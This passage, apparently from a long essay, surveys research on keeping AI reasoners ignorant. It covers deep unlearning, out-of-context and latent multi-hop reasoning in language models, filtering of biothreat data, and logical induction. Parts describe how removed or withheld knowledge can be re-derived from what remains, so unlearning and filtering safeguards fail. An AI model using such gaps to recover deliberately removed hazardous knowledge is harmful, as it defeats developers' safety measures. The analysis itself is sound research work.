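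Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example from an invented family. The target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. One of the rules says that if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is also Z, then X's child is Y:

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

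The rule would be wrong about stepchildren, but the definition takes the rules as given. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts it has lost and R the rules. Write Ω for everything that the rules can derive from a set of facts. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

To meet this condition, the model has to lose either the fact about Camila's husband or the one about Wyatt's father. If its knowledge also includes the fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother, that fact must go too, because another rule derives the target from it alone. If its knowledge includes the facts that Wyatt has a brother and that Camila is the brother's mother, it must lose one of those two. None of the lost facts may follow from what remains, so the search for premises has to continue backwards from each of them. Deeply unlearning one target can require removing more than ten facts.

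A deep unlearning set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. As with remainders, there is often more than one. An algorithm by Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the family facts.

Their dataset describes 100 fictitious people through 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about families. They trained four fairly small language models on these facts, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. They measured how much each method removed of the minimal set it came closest to removing completely, and what share of the other facts the model kept.

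No method scored 0.8 on both measures. The methods either left the target deducible or lost more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model becomes less likely to state the target, came closest. When it removed at least 80% of a minimal set from Llama2-7b, the model kept 77% of the other facts.

Even the 80% threshold is lenient, because at least one derivation of the target remains intact unless a method removes an entire minimal set.

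Gradient ascent did much better at the easier task of removing only the target, and doing so reduced accuracy on other facts only slightly. Deep unlearning also damaged some kinds of facts more than others. In the two larger models, gradient ascent left more than 80% of the biographical facts intact but only about 60% of the family facts. Family facts resemble the targets and share premises with them, so they correspond to the nearby questions that an exclusion is supposed to leave unaffected.

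Such tidy rules rarely connect real facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, point out that someone could infer who runs a company from reports of who attends its board meetings and signs its decisions. Like the electricity bill for the basement, this evidence supports the target without proving it.

The researchers tested unlearning on real facts from a database built partly from Wikipedia. For each target fact, they collected the related facts that the model still knew and asked a second language model to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly these supported the target. For example, after unlearning, one model was much less certain that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still connected the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and knew that this company owned Brookfield Place, so the second model could infer the firm's connection to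 the building.

In most of the tests, taking related facts into account reduced the measured success of unlearning by at least 20%. Results varied greatly between models. One method cut support for its targets by 0.585 in a Llama model (a cut of 1 would leave none), while leaving about 94% of the model's answers on nearby facts unchanged. The same method cut support by only 0.004 in a Qwen model.

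How well a model seems to have forgotten a fact also depends on the form of the question. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that require the forgotten fact without naming it. For example, they asked on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. One unlearning method reduced a Llama model's accuracy by 59% on direct questions and 64% on questions that linked facts in a chain, but by only 28% on questions that required reasoning from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A".

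### Cutting every supporting path

Removing every premise would erase far too much knowledge, so Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to find a set of premises that is enough to remove while erasing as little as possible. In one of their examples, a model no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings, but it may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Their method has three stages.

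1. **Search.** They ask the model what it knows about Ron, collect the names in its answer and check which ones it can connect to him. They repeat this for each new name until a chain of facts reaches Ginny. They also use a tool called the Jacobian lens, which converts the model's internal activity into words, to find related names missing from the answer.
2. **Pruning.** Another language model judges whether the facts in each chain really support the target. The researchers discard chains that don't, and those containing a fact that the model does not know with enough confidence.
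3. **Minimum cut.** Each remaining fact has a cost equal to the model's confidence in it. An algorithm finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain. The researchers then train the model to forget this set along with the target.

This is close to contracting a belief base, where the chains are the kernels and the model's confidence measures how much each belief is worth keeping.

The researchers built a reference graph of 4,122 relations from the seven Harry Potter books. For each of two models, they chose as targets the 100 facts with the most supporting paths in the graph, counting only facts that the model knew. They tried five unlearning methods. One, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the statements to forget as bad examples and makes them less likely than they were in the original model. The version below also trains the model on facts it should keep. It gave these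 results on Google's Gemma4-31B:

| What the researchers tried to remove | Facts to forget | Weakening of supporting paths | Agreement on nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the targets | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| The targets and all the supporting facts they found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| The targets and the minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Agreement on nearby facts is the share of questions that the model answers as it did before. The questions cover facts within three steps of a target, excluding the facts that support it. Removing all the supporting facts broke nearly every path but changed about four in five of these answers. The minimum cut preserved most of the answers but weakened the paths much less.

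The balance was better on Qwen3.5-27B, where the same method with the minimum cut scored 0.883 for weakening paths and 0.891 for nearby facts. With only the targets removed, the scores were 0.555 and 0.948.

The minimum cut gives the model more examples to forget, which might explain the improvement. To check, the researchers trained Qwen on an equal number of examples about the targets alone. The minimum cut still weakened the paths more with all five methods, by 0.033 to 0.167, but agreement on nearby facts was lower each time.

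Removing only the target can even strengthen the paths that support it. Three of the five methods had this effect on Qwen, on average, when the researchers used a form of training that adjusts a small set of added weights.

### What the score measures

Wang and colleagues score each supporting path in the reference graph by taking the fact in which the model has least confidence and calculating how far that confidence has fallen. If the model gets any fact on the path wrong, or answers "unknown", the path scores 1. They average these scores over the paths for each target and then over the targets, so a score of 0.583 does not mean that the model can no longer deduce 58% of the targets.

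The score therefore measures confidence in the supporting facts, not whether the model can deduce the target from what it still knows. A target with nine of its ten paths broken could still be easy to deduce, because one intact path is enough. A badly damaged model can also get a perfect score. After gradient ascent on all the supporting facts, Gemma scored 1.000 for weakening paths, but zero for agreement on nearby facts and zero on a test of general reasoning.

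The ratings that Wei and colleagues used are closer to a direct test, since the second model tries to infer the target. But the ratings measure what that model can infer, and the model that underwent unlearning may be able to infer more or less.

Both approaches can also miss routes to the target. On Gemma, the search and pruning left 1,376 paths, compared with 2,794 in the reference graph. Neither is designed to detect a fact that a model could infer from hints scattered through its training data.

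### What determines the price

Forgetting became less effective as the number of targets rose. With the minimum cut on Qwen, the average score over the five methods was 0.9913 for 50 targets, 0.9152 for 100 and 0.7294 for 200.

Wang and colleagues added targets in order of how many supporting paths they had, starting with the most, and the first 50 had the best scores. The results therefore don't show that well-connected facts are harder to remove. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have found a smaller share of the paths for later targets, leaving more of those paths outside the cut.

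The damage to nearby facts is better evidence that connections increase how much else is lost when a model forgets a fact. In the invented families, facts about relatives were damaged more than facts about jobs and birthplaces. *GONE* (2026) reports similar damage from a method meant to confine forgetting to the target. The model also became less accurate on nearby facts that were entangled with the target in meaning.

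Removing premises therefore works in principle, but how many the reasoner must forget depends on how densely the target fact is connected to the rest of what it knows. If there is only one way to derive the target, the reasoner may need to forget just one other fact. For a fact about a large family, it may need to forget more than ten, any of which may also help answer questions about other relatives.

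To lose the conclusion about 333, the mathematician would have to give up much more, namely general rules of arithmetic. By contrast, a model that has forgotten who Wyatt's father is cannot work it out if nothing it still knows implies the answer, though it could relearn it from a family photograph with names on the back.

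## How language models combine facts learned separately

A reasoner can decline to draw a conclusion only if drawing it is a separate step. A mathematician takes such a step when working out whether 333 is prime, but a trained system might learn some consequences of its training data without one. Language models are useful for testing this because researchers can choose a model's training texts and then ask it about something not stated in any of them.

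Pretraining makes many small changes to a model's numerical weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller set of examples. Out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion from training data without the steps appearing in the prompt or in anything the model writes.

### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and unnamed places with labels such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the labeled place, and no document identified it. When the researchers asked what the labels stood for, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer a question about the city.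 When asked to pick a typical food of City 50337, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighboring countries.

This was one of five tasks:

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances to known cities | Which city a label stands for | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Coin flips | How often each coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but usually some sign of the right answer |
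| Functions | Inputs and outputs | A rule such as x + 14 | Defined most of the simple rules, struggled with complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed rules | Which two of five rules produced them | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | The hidden values | 80% average probability for the right value |

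A model might answer "x + 14" regardless of its training, so the researchers needed a baseline. They usually used the probability that the model gave the same answer when asked about a different label. With 19 functions, a model that names one at random scores 1/19 on average. The fine-tuned models beat the baselines on all five tasks.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. On three of these, it was no better at predicting new examples of the training data, so a better grasp of that data doesn't explain its advantage there. But the researchers called the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complex structures, and doubted that models of the time would show it where it mattered for safety. Their data were also much tidier than ordinary text, with about 5,000 examples for each city.

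Whether a model can refrain from an inference depends most on when it makes the inference. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and allowed no written reasoning, the model essentially failed to identify cities, coins or hidden values. The fine-tuned model therefore probably learned the answer during training, rather than recalling its documents and working it out when asked. Its only training task was to predict distances, and connecting the label to what it already knew about Paris would have improved its predictions. Yudkowsky expected something similar of an AI that predicts electricity bills without a model of the basement.

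Later experiments found the same ability in other settings. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, without any examples of their conversations. After seeing typical replies, the model could name at least one of the chatbots. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions models that learned to choose risky options and could then describe themselves as risky.

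### True and false conclusions from one mechanism

Models can learn conclusions that don't follow from their training data. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. The data gave everyone's city but stated a language for only a fifth of them. When the Parisians in that fifth spoke French, the models inferred that Raul, who also lived in Paris, spoke French. When they programmed in Java instead, the models inferred that Raul did too.

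The researchers measured this by ranking the possible answers by probability, with 0 as the top rank. For real pairs of cities and languages, the right answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. They also tried four kinds of arbitrary pairing, such as professions with colors. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and pairing, the answer that fitted the pattern had an average rank below 2, compared with 4.5 for a random ordering of the ten candidates. As few as four people for each pairing were enough to teach the pattern.

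Huang and colleagues explain this with a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which the product of two matrices turns the input into an answer. Keeping the matrices separate during training favors a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). Roughly, such a product reuses a few patterns instead of storing each person's facts separately. Once the weights connect Paris with French for enough people, storing "Raul lives in Paris" by reusing those patterns also connects Raul with French. The same network with a single combined matrix did not learn to make this connection.

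This is association, because the process never checks whether living in Paris is a reason to speak French. It can still restore information that a designer tried to exclude. If the designer deletes only the statement that Raul speaks French and leaves in a few examples of other Parisians who speak it, they should expect the model to supply the deleted fact.

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied relations closer to logic. They introduced new symbols, trained models on statements such as a < b and b < c, and tested them on a < c. Training changed only the new symbols' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. The models mostly did better than chance but were not consistent on every question.

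The embeddings had an orderly structure, and the analysis suggested that the main reasoning happened during training. One can picture training as placing a, b and c in order along a line. Each placement helps predict a statement in the data, and together they already put a before c. Such a model never had a chance to decline the inference, so a disposition to abstain could at most stop it from using or stating the result.

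### Facts that stay apart

Other consequences, including some that look simpler, do not appear in this way. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts, they fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

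The reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes training on reversed text as well. A theorem in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers an explanation for a simplified network. The network would need to store the reverse fact in a separate block of weights, but training on forward statements leaves that block at zero.

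Other training methods, such as having the model fill in hidden words, reduce the problem. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that these methods work only if training also makes the model predict the name. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries, so it has apparently learned a second fact instead of deriving it from the first.

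The contrast with Treutlein's experiment is less sharp than it looks, because its models could invert the functions they had learned. The researchers suggest that the models could use prior knowledge of inverting functions, whereas no general knowledge connects a film with an invented director.

Answering a two-hop question requires two facts, and the first supplies the subject of the second. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 married couples. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included questions about where the first person's spouse was born, answered both with and without written steps. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples.

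All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the single facts and did well on the combined question when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect assigned the right city hardly more probability than a random one. This result meets the stricter standard for ignorance, which requires that a reasoner not even become more confident of the target conclusion.

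Two attempts to help the models combine the facts failed. In one, the researchers trained the first fact into earlier layers and the second into later layers, so that the model could look them up in the right order. In the other, they trained the model to represent Hay internally when it processed "Russ's spouse". Putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt did work.

Models could also sometimes combine two facts when they had learned one of them in pretraining. For example, after fine-tuning on the favorite programming languages of fictitious people, a Llama model could sometimes name the creator of a given person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps.

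Balesni and colleagues speculate that the difficulty lies in the name that links the two facts. Training on the first fact teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, the second teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input, and the two may need different internal forms. When the model writes the name down, the output becomes an input. This doesn't obviously explain why learning one fact in pretraining helps, which the researchers also found surprising.

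### How many steps models can take silently

Two years later, models could often combine two facts, but much less reliably from memory than from a prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, with written reasoning turned off. The models combined two facts 100% of the time when the prompt contained them, but only 37–64% of the time from memory. With four or more facts from memory, they succeeded at most 12% of the time, although they knew every fact in the chain.

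*Omanic* (2026) reports a similar gap. Even when models answered every component of a question correctly, their direct answers to the whole question were right only about 60% of the time.

Questions about real facts may overstate how well models combine facts, since a model could have read the answer somewhere. In stricter tests with invented facts, models mostly fail to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could often name a person's friend and, when asked separately, give that friend's birthday. But they could rarely answer a single question asking when the person's friend was born if the training data had no combined questions about the people involved.

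Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed a network that almost perfectly answers questions that require combining two separately learned facts, if it trains only on the answers. When it trained on every word, as language models normally do, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it still recalled both facts.

Combining facts can be hard for language models even when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Models with 8 billion parameters, tested straight after pretraining on a trillion tokens, could not reliably do better than guessing among the three years mentioned.

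The largest commercial models can do far more. In a LessWrong post from September 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions he had made up. One asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the one after whom a certain city's airport is named, and Subramani made the city progressively harder to identify:

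| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning text for any answer. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three, though he wrote only 24 prompts and calls the study unsystematic. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, without written reasoning, has a 50% chance of solving problems that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Subramani puts the figure for earlier models at two or three minutes.

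He suspects that the reason is looping, in which a network passes its internal state through the same layers more than once, giving it several chances to look up a fact. Raschka notes that a larger model would also do more computation before each word, and that what is known about Astra's design comes from press reports. Looping can't be sufficient, because one of the networks that failed Zhang and Chen's test was looped.

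Like the limits on Ana and Ben, a limit on how many reasoning steps a model can take without writing them out applies regardless of the conclusion, and a better model may be able to take more of these steps.

### What withheld data can still imply

Developers can try to keep a model ignorant of a subject by removing texts about it before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for material related to biological threats, which flags documents using a list of terms and then checks them with a trained classifier. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), such filtering withstands later fine-tuning better than deleting knowledge after training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made relearning even harder by also training a model against medical text during pretraining. That model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained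 with filtering alone did.

These methods target whole subjects, so a model lacks the conclusion because it lacks many of the premises. They also remove related knowledge. One filter that *Beyond Data Filtering* discusses caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) considers removing individual tokens because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents.

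*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that even when a filter works perfectly and the model is independent of the excluded data, the remaining data can still help with the task the excluded data were about.

Withholding data from training works best for an isolated fact that nothing else in the training data supports. Withholding a single conclusion while keeping its premises is much harder. If the remaining texts share a pattern that includes the conclusion, the model may learn it from the pattern without inferring it separately. If the conclusion depends on two facts that never appear together, the model may lack it when it has to answer immediately, but it can still reach the conclusion by writing out the steps or when a user puts both facts in the prompt.

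Deleting every sentence that states that 333 is not prime would therefore achieve very little. A model that has learned the digit-sum rule from other numbers would probably apply it to 333, and it could also write out the division. Searching the filtered data for the forbidden statement would not reveal this problem to the designer, because the statement would be absent, just as no document in Treutlein's experiment stated that City 50337 was Paris.

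## Logical uncertainty: confidence without a derivation

Even if a designer blocked every proof that 333 is not prime, the mathematician could still become almost certain of it. There are 20 odd three-digit numbers whose digits add up to 9, from 117 to 801. A mathematician who had never heard of the digit-sum rule could test the other 19 by division and find that none is prime. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that a pattern seen in n cases out of n will hold in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 20/21 when n is 19. The mathematician would then be about 95% confident that 333 is not prime, having done no calculation with 333 except adding up its digits.

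Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic and mathematics already settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, thinking won't help you predict it. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you are uncertain only because you haven't done the calculation. Thinking should then change your credence, but it is hard to say what your credence should be before you have finished.

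### Odds on a theorem

Standard probability theory requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth. A common defense of this requirement is that people who violate it will accept bets they are certain to lose, which is irrational. For example, a mathematician who pays 33 cents for a ticket worth a dollar only if 333 is prime is certain to lose the 33 cents. But to profit this way, a bookmaker only needs to know some mathematics that the customer doesn't. In 1967, Leonard Savage complained that the theory would require anyone betting on a remote digit of π to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

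Ian Hacking replied in the same year with a weaker requirement, that people be certain only of the logical truths they know to be logical truths. Under this requirement, the mathematician who buys the ticket is unlucky rather than irrational. It permits a credence of one third that 333 is prime, but also 0.001 or 0.999. As Garrabrant and colleagues object, relaxing the rules until somebody finds a proof leaves open what to believe in the meantime.

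Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) starts from a case in the history of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and when general relativity explained the shift, physicists took this as strong evidence for the theory. Yet they were already certain of the shift, and updating on something you are already certain of doesn't change any probabilities. Garber answered that their confidence rose because they learned that general relativity implies the shift. He therefore let people have credences in statements of the form "A implies C", which he treated as basic statements, provided those credences respect modus ponens.

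That condition has a consequence for the exclusion. If the mathematician is certain of the premises A, then

cr(C) ≥ cr(A implies C)

A mathematician who is 95% sure that the rules of arithmetic imply that 333 is not prime must be at least 95% sure that 333 is not prime, even without having found a proof.

Philosophers disagree about whether Garber solved his original problem. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this kind can solve it and that ordinary Bayesian methods already do. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* finds later versions either unsound or under-motivated. The inequality needs only the condition about modus ponens, so it holds however the dispute about Mercury is resolved.

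In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's credences need to be coherent only within a limited collection of sentences, given the deductions the reasoner can carry out there. If the collection contains "333 is prime" and "333 is odd" but nothing about multiplication, the reasoner can coherently give "333 is prime" a credence of one third. This would suit a designer who wants to keep the reasoner from deriving that 333 is not prime, except that the collection has to grow as the reasoner takes on more questions. To count the primes below 340, for example, the reasoner needs many more sentences, and its old credence may not be coherent with them.

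### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard weaker than omniscience that still ruled out bad guesses. They imagined a stock market in which each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a credence of one third that 333 is prime means a price of 33 cents.

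Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. By day n, for example, it might have output every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that place orders based on the prices, and each must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. By the time a proof appears, the trader has spent some fixed sum. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar, so the profits have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues define this generally by valuing a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

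*Logical Induction* proved that such a reasoner exists and gave an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm combines a growing number of traders, each with a budget, into one large trader, then looks for prices at which that trader can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because the traders must respond smoothly to small changes in price. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, a statement such as "the price of this share is below 50 cents today" would have no stable price, since traders would buy at any price under 50 cents and sell at any other.

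The result that matters most here concerns any list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. If Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth theorem on the nth day, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

The proof uses a trader that buys a share of φₙ whenever it costs less than, say, 95 cents on day n. The trader waits until the deductive process proves φₙ, however long that takes, and then looks for the next bargain. Each round earns at least 5 cents. If the bargains never stopped, the trader's profits would be unlimited, which a logical inductor does not allow, so the bargains must eventually stop.

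For instance, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on any one input proves the claim for that input. The inductor eventually becomes confident about each new input long before anyone could finish running the program on it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check some of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims and learned to trust the others.

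Some traders can move a statement's price without any opinion about whether it is true. If "333 is prime" and "333 is not prime" both cost 40 cents, buying one share of each costs 80 cents and is certain to return a dollar. Once the market has settled every other number below 340, shares in "333 is not prime" and "there are 68 primes below 340" are worth the same. A trader who notices that one is cheaper will buy it and sell the other, so credence in the prime count carries over to the statement about 333. A designer who froze the price of "333 is prime" would also have to freeze the price of every statement tied to it.

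Blocking the proof of a statement also does little to stop a reasoner from becoming confident in it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) contrasts logical induction with a simple market on provability, where a share pays only when someone proves the statement. In that market, if nobody could ever prove or refute "333 is prime", shares in the statement and in its negation would both be worthless. In a logical inductor, the two prices must still approach a total of $1, so the reasoner has to give some credence to at least one of them. If the published theorems never settle a statement, its price can't approach $0 or $1, but it could still end up at 98 cents.

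### How much the theorem promises

All this holds only in the long run. The theorem about lists doesn't specify the day on which the bargains stop, and it guarantees nothing about a particular statement on a particular day. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so a designer could hold "333 is prime" at 33 cents for the first trillion days, but not forever. Once the deductive process had ruled the statement out, a trader would sell a share every day at a profit.

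There is also no general way to calculate how long an inductor needs. Suppose a program could take any statement and compute a day by which it would cost more than 99 cents if it were provable, and could do the same for every other threshold below a dollar. That program could decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do. The algorithm's inventors describe its running time as "abysmal" and don't intend it for practical use. Unlike Elga and Rayo's Watson, it has no way of choosing what to work on next.

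Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no algorithm can approximate beliefs that meet three conditions at once: they are at least weakly coherent, they avoid unfounded certainty, and they approach certainty in every generalization whose instances all turn out true. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues this line of work.

Logical induction is therefore weak evidence about how fast a real reasoner would come to believe something it hasn't proved, but better evidence that forming such beliefs is not a mistake. If a reasoner refused to raise its credence in a pattern until it had proved each case, a fairly simple trader could make money by betting against its credences.

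### A number that is almost certainly prime

Real computers do something similar whenever they choose large primes for encryption. They often use the Miller–Rabin test, which works like this for 333:

1. Subtract 1 and keep halving until the result is odd. This gives 332, 166 and 83.
2. Choose a base at random, for example 2. Raise it to the power 83 and keep the remainder after division by 333, which is 50.
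3. Square 50 to get 2500, and again keep the remainder, which is 169.
4. If 333 were prime, the first remainder would have to be 1 or 332, or the second would have to be 332.

None of these holds, so 333 is not prime. In fact every base from 2 to 331 gives it away.

A prime passes the test with every base, while a composite number passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases. So one round with a random base misses a composite number with probability at most 1/4, and 20 independent rounds all miss it with probability at most (1/4)²⁰, or about 9 in 10 trillion.

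That figure is the chance that a composite number passes. To get the chance that a number which has passed is composite, we also need to know how common primes are. Among odd numbers of 1024 binary digits, about one in 355 is prime, so a randomly chosen one starts with odds of about 354 to 1 in favor of being composite. After 20 passes, Bayes' rule gives odds of at most

354 × (1/4)²⁰ ≈ 354 × 9.1 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰

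The chance that the number is composite is now at most about 3 in 10 billion. Nobody has proved that it is prime, but few mathematicians would claim that their published proofs are this reliable.

The starting odds matter little after 20 passes. If a known swindler supplied the number and you began with odds of a million to one against its being prime, 20 passes would still leave only about one chance in a million that it was composite. (You would have to choose the bases yourself, because a swindler who could predict them might construct a composite number that passes.) But the calculation does need some starting odds, even though whether a given number is prime is fixed, not random. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements and concludes that some subjectivity is unavoidable. Two sensible people can therefore start with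 different odds, though 20 passes will leave them with little disagreement of any practical importance.

Suppose a designer wants to stop a reasoner from concluding that a certain 1024-bit number is prime. Forbidding proofs achieves almost nothing, because the reasoner can still become confident by running a probabilistic primality test. The designer must also forbid such tests and any other calculation that a prime is much more likely to pass than a composite number.

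### Predicting a calculation instead of doing it

A stricter designer might tell the reasoner not to gather any evidence about p, including by carrying out a specific derivation that would settle it. Whether this keeps the reasoner ignorant depends on what it expects the derivation to show.

Suppose the reasoner knows that the derivation is sound and would end in either p or not-p. It is 95% sure that the result would be p. If the result would be p, then p is true, and if it would be not-p, then p is false. So

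cr(p) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

The reasoner already has a credence of 95% without having carried out any of the derivation. Completing the derivation would move the credence to 100% or 0%, but the expected change is zero.

Ordinary probability theory has the same rule for evidence. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them Miss Scarlet was the murderer already believes it today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version for logical inductors, whose current credences come to match the credences they expect to have later, though this result, like their others, holds only in the long run.

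The reasoner could have credences that don't fit together, but it would then accept trades that guarantee a loss. Suppose it is 95% sure that the calculation would show 333 not to be prime, but only 67% sure that 333 isn't prime. It would buy a ticket on the first statement for 95 cents and sell one on the second for 67. The two tickets always pay out together, so it would lose 28 cents for certain. Hacking's leniency doesn't apply here, because it covers only logical facts that the person doesn't know. This reasoner knows the calculation is sound, and so knows that the tickets are equivalent.

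The argument becomes weaker if the derivation might be faulty or never finish. If the reasoner thinks there is a 60% chance that the derivation would yield p and a 40% chance that it would run forever, it follows only that the reasoner's credence in p is at least 60%. The argument cannot start if the reasoner has no opinion about what the derivation would show, like the geometer who never wonders about 333.

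A reasoner can most easily remain ignorant of a calculation's result when it cannot predict it. If asked for the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰, it has no known shortcut and no reason to favor any digit, so it should give each of the ten a credence of about 10%. Those credences stay the same if it declines to calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor also settles on the right frequency for a sequence of statements that no efficient trader can predict. By contrast, the mathematician who has tested the 19 other numbers can already predict with confidence what the calculation about 333 would show.

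A designer who expects the reasoner to improve can rely less on abstaining from a calculation to keep it ignorant of the result, because a better reasoner is usually also better at guessing that result.

### What a ban gives away

An instruction not to work something out can itself be evidence about the answer. A child whose father says in December not to open the wardrobe can guess that it probably holds Christmas presents.

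The size of the effect depends on how likely the ban would have been under each answer. Suppose the mathematician begins with a credence of two thirds that 333 is not prime, then receives an order never to work it out. They have heard that the designers are protecting numbers with secret factors, and guess that the designers would ban 40% of composite numbers but only 10% of primes. Bayes' rule gives

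(2/3 × 0.4) / (2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

The order has raised their credence from 67% to 89%. If they thought both kinds of number were equally likely to be banned, their credence would have stayed at 67%.

So the designer should choose what to forbid by a rule that doesn't depend on the answer, and the reasoner has to know or believe that this is the rule. Choosing numbers at random would work, but someone who wants to hide a particular fact has normally chosen it because of what it is. The designer could instead forbid a whole range, such as the primality of every number from 300 to 400. That reveals nothing about 333 in particular, but it also prevents the mathematician from saying whether 331 or 337 is prime. Silence can reveal information just as an order can, and scientists have sometimes guessed at secret research because colleagues stopped publishing.

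### Believing an answer and being able to produce it

A reasoner can learn only a limited amount in these ways. It can believe that a statement is true without having the proof or what the proof would have provided, such as a number's factors or a method.

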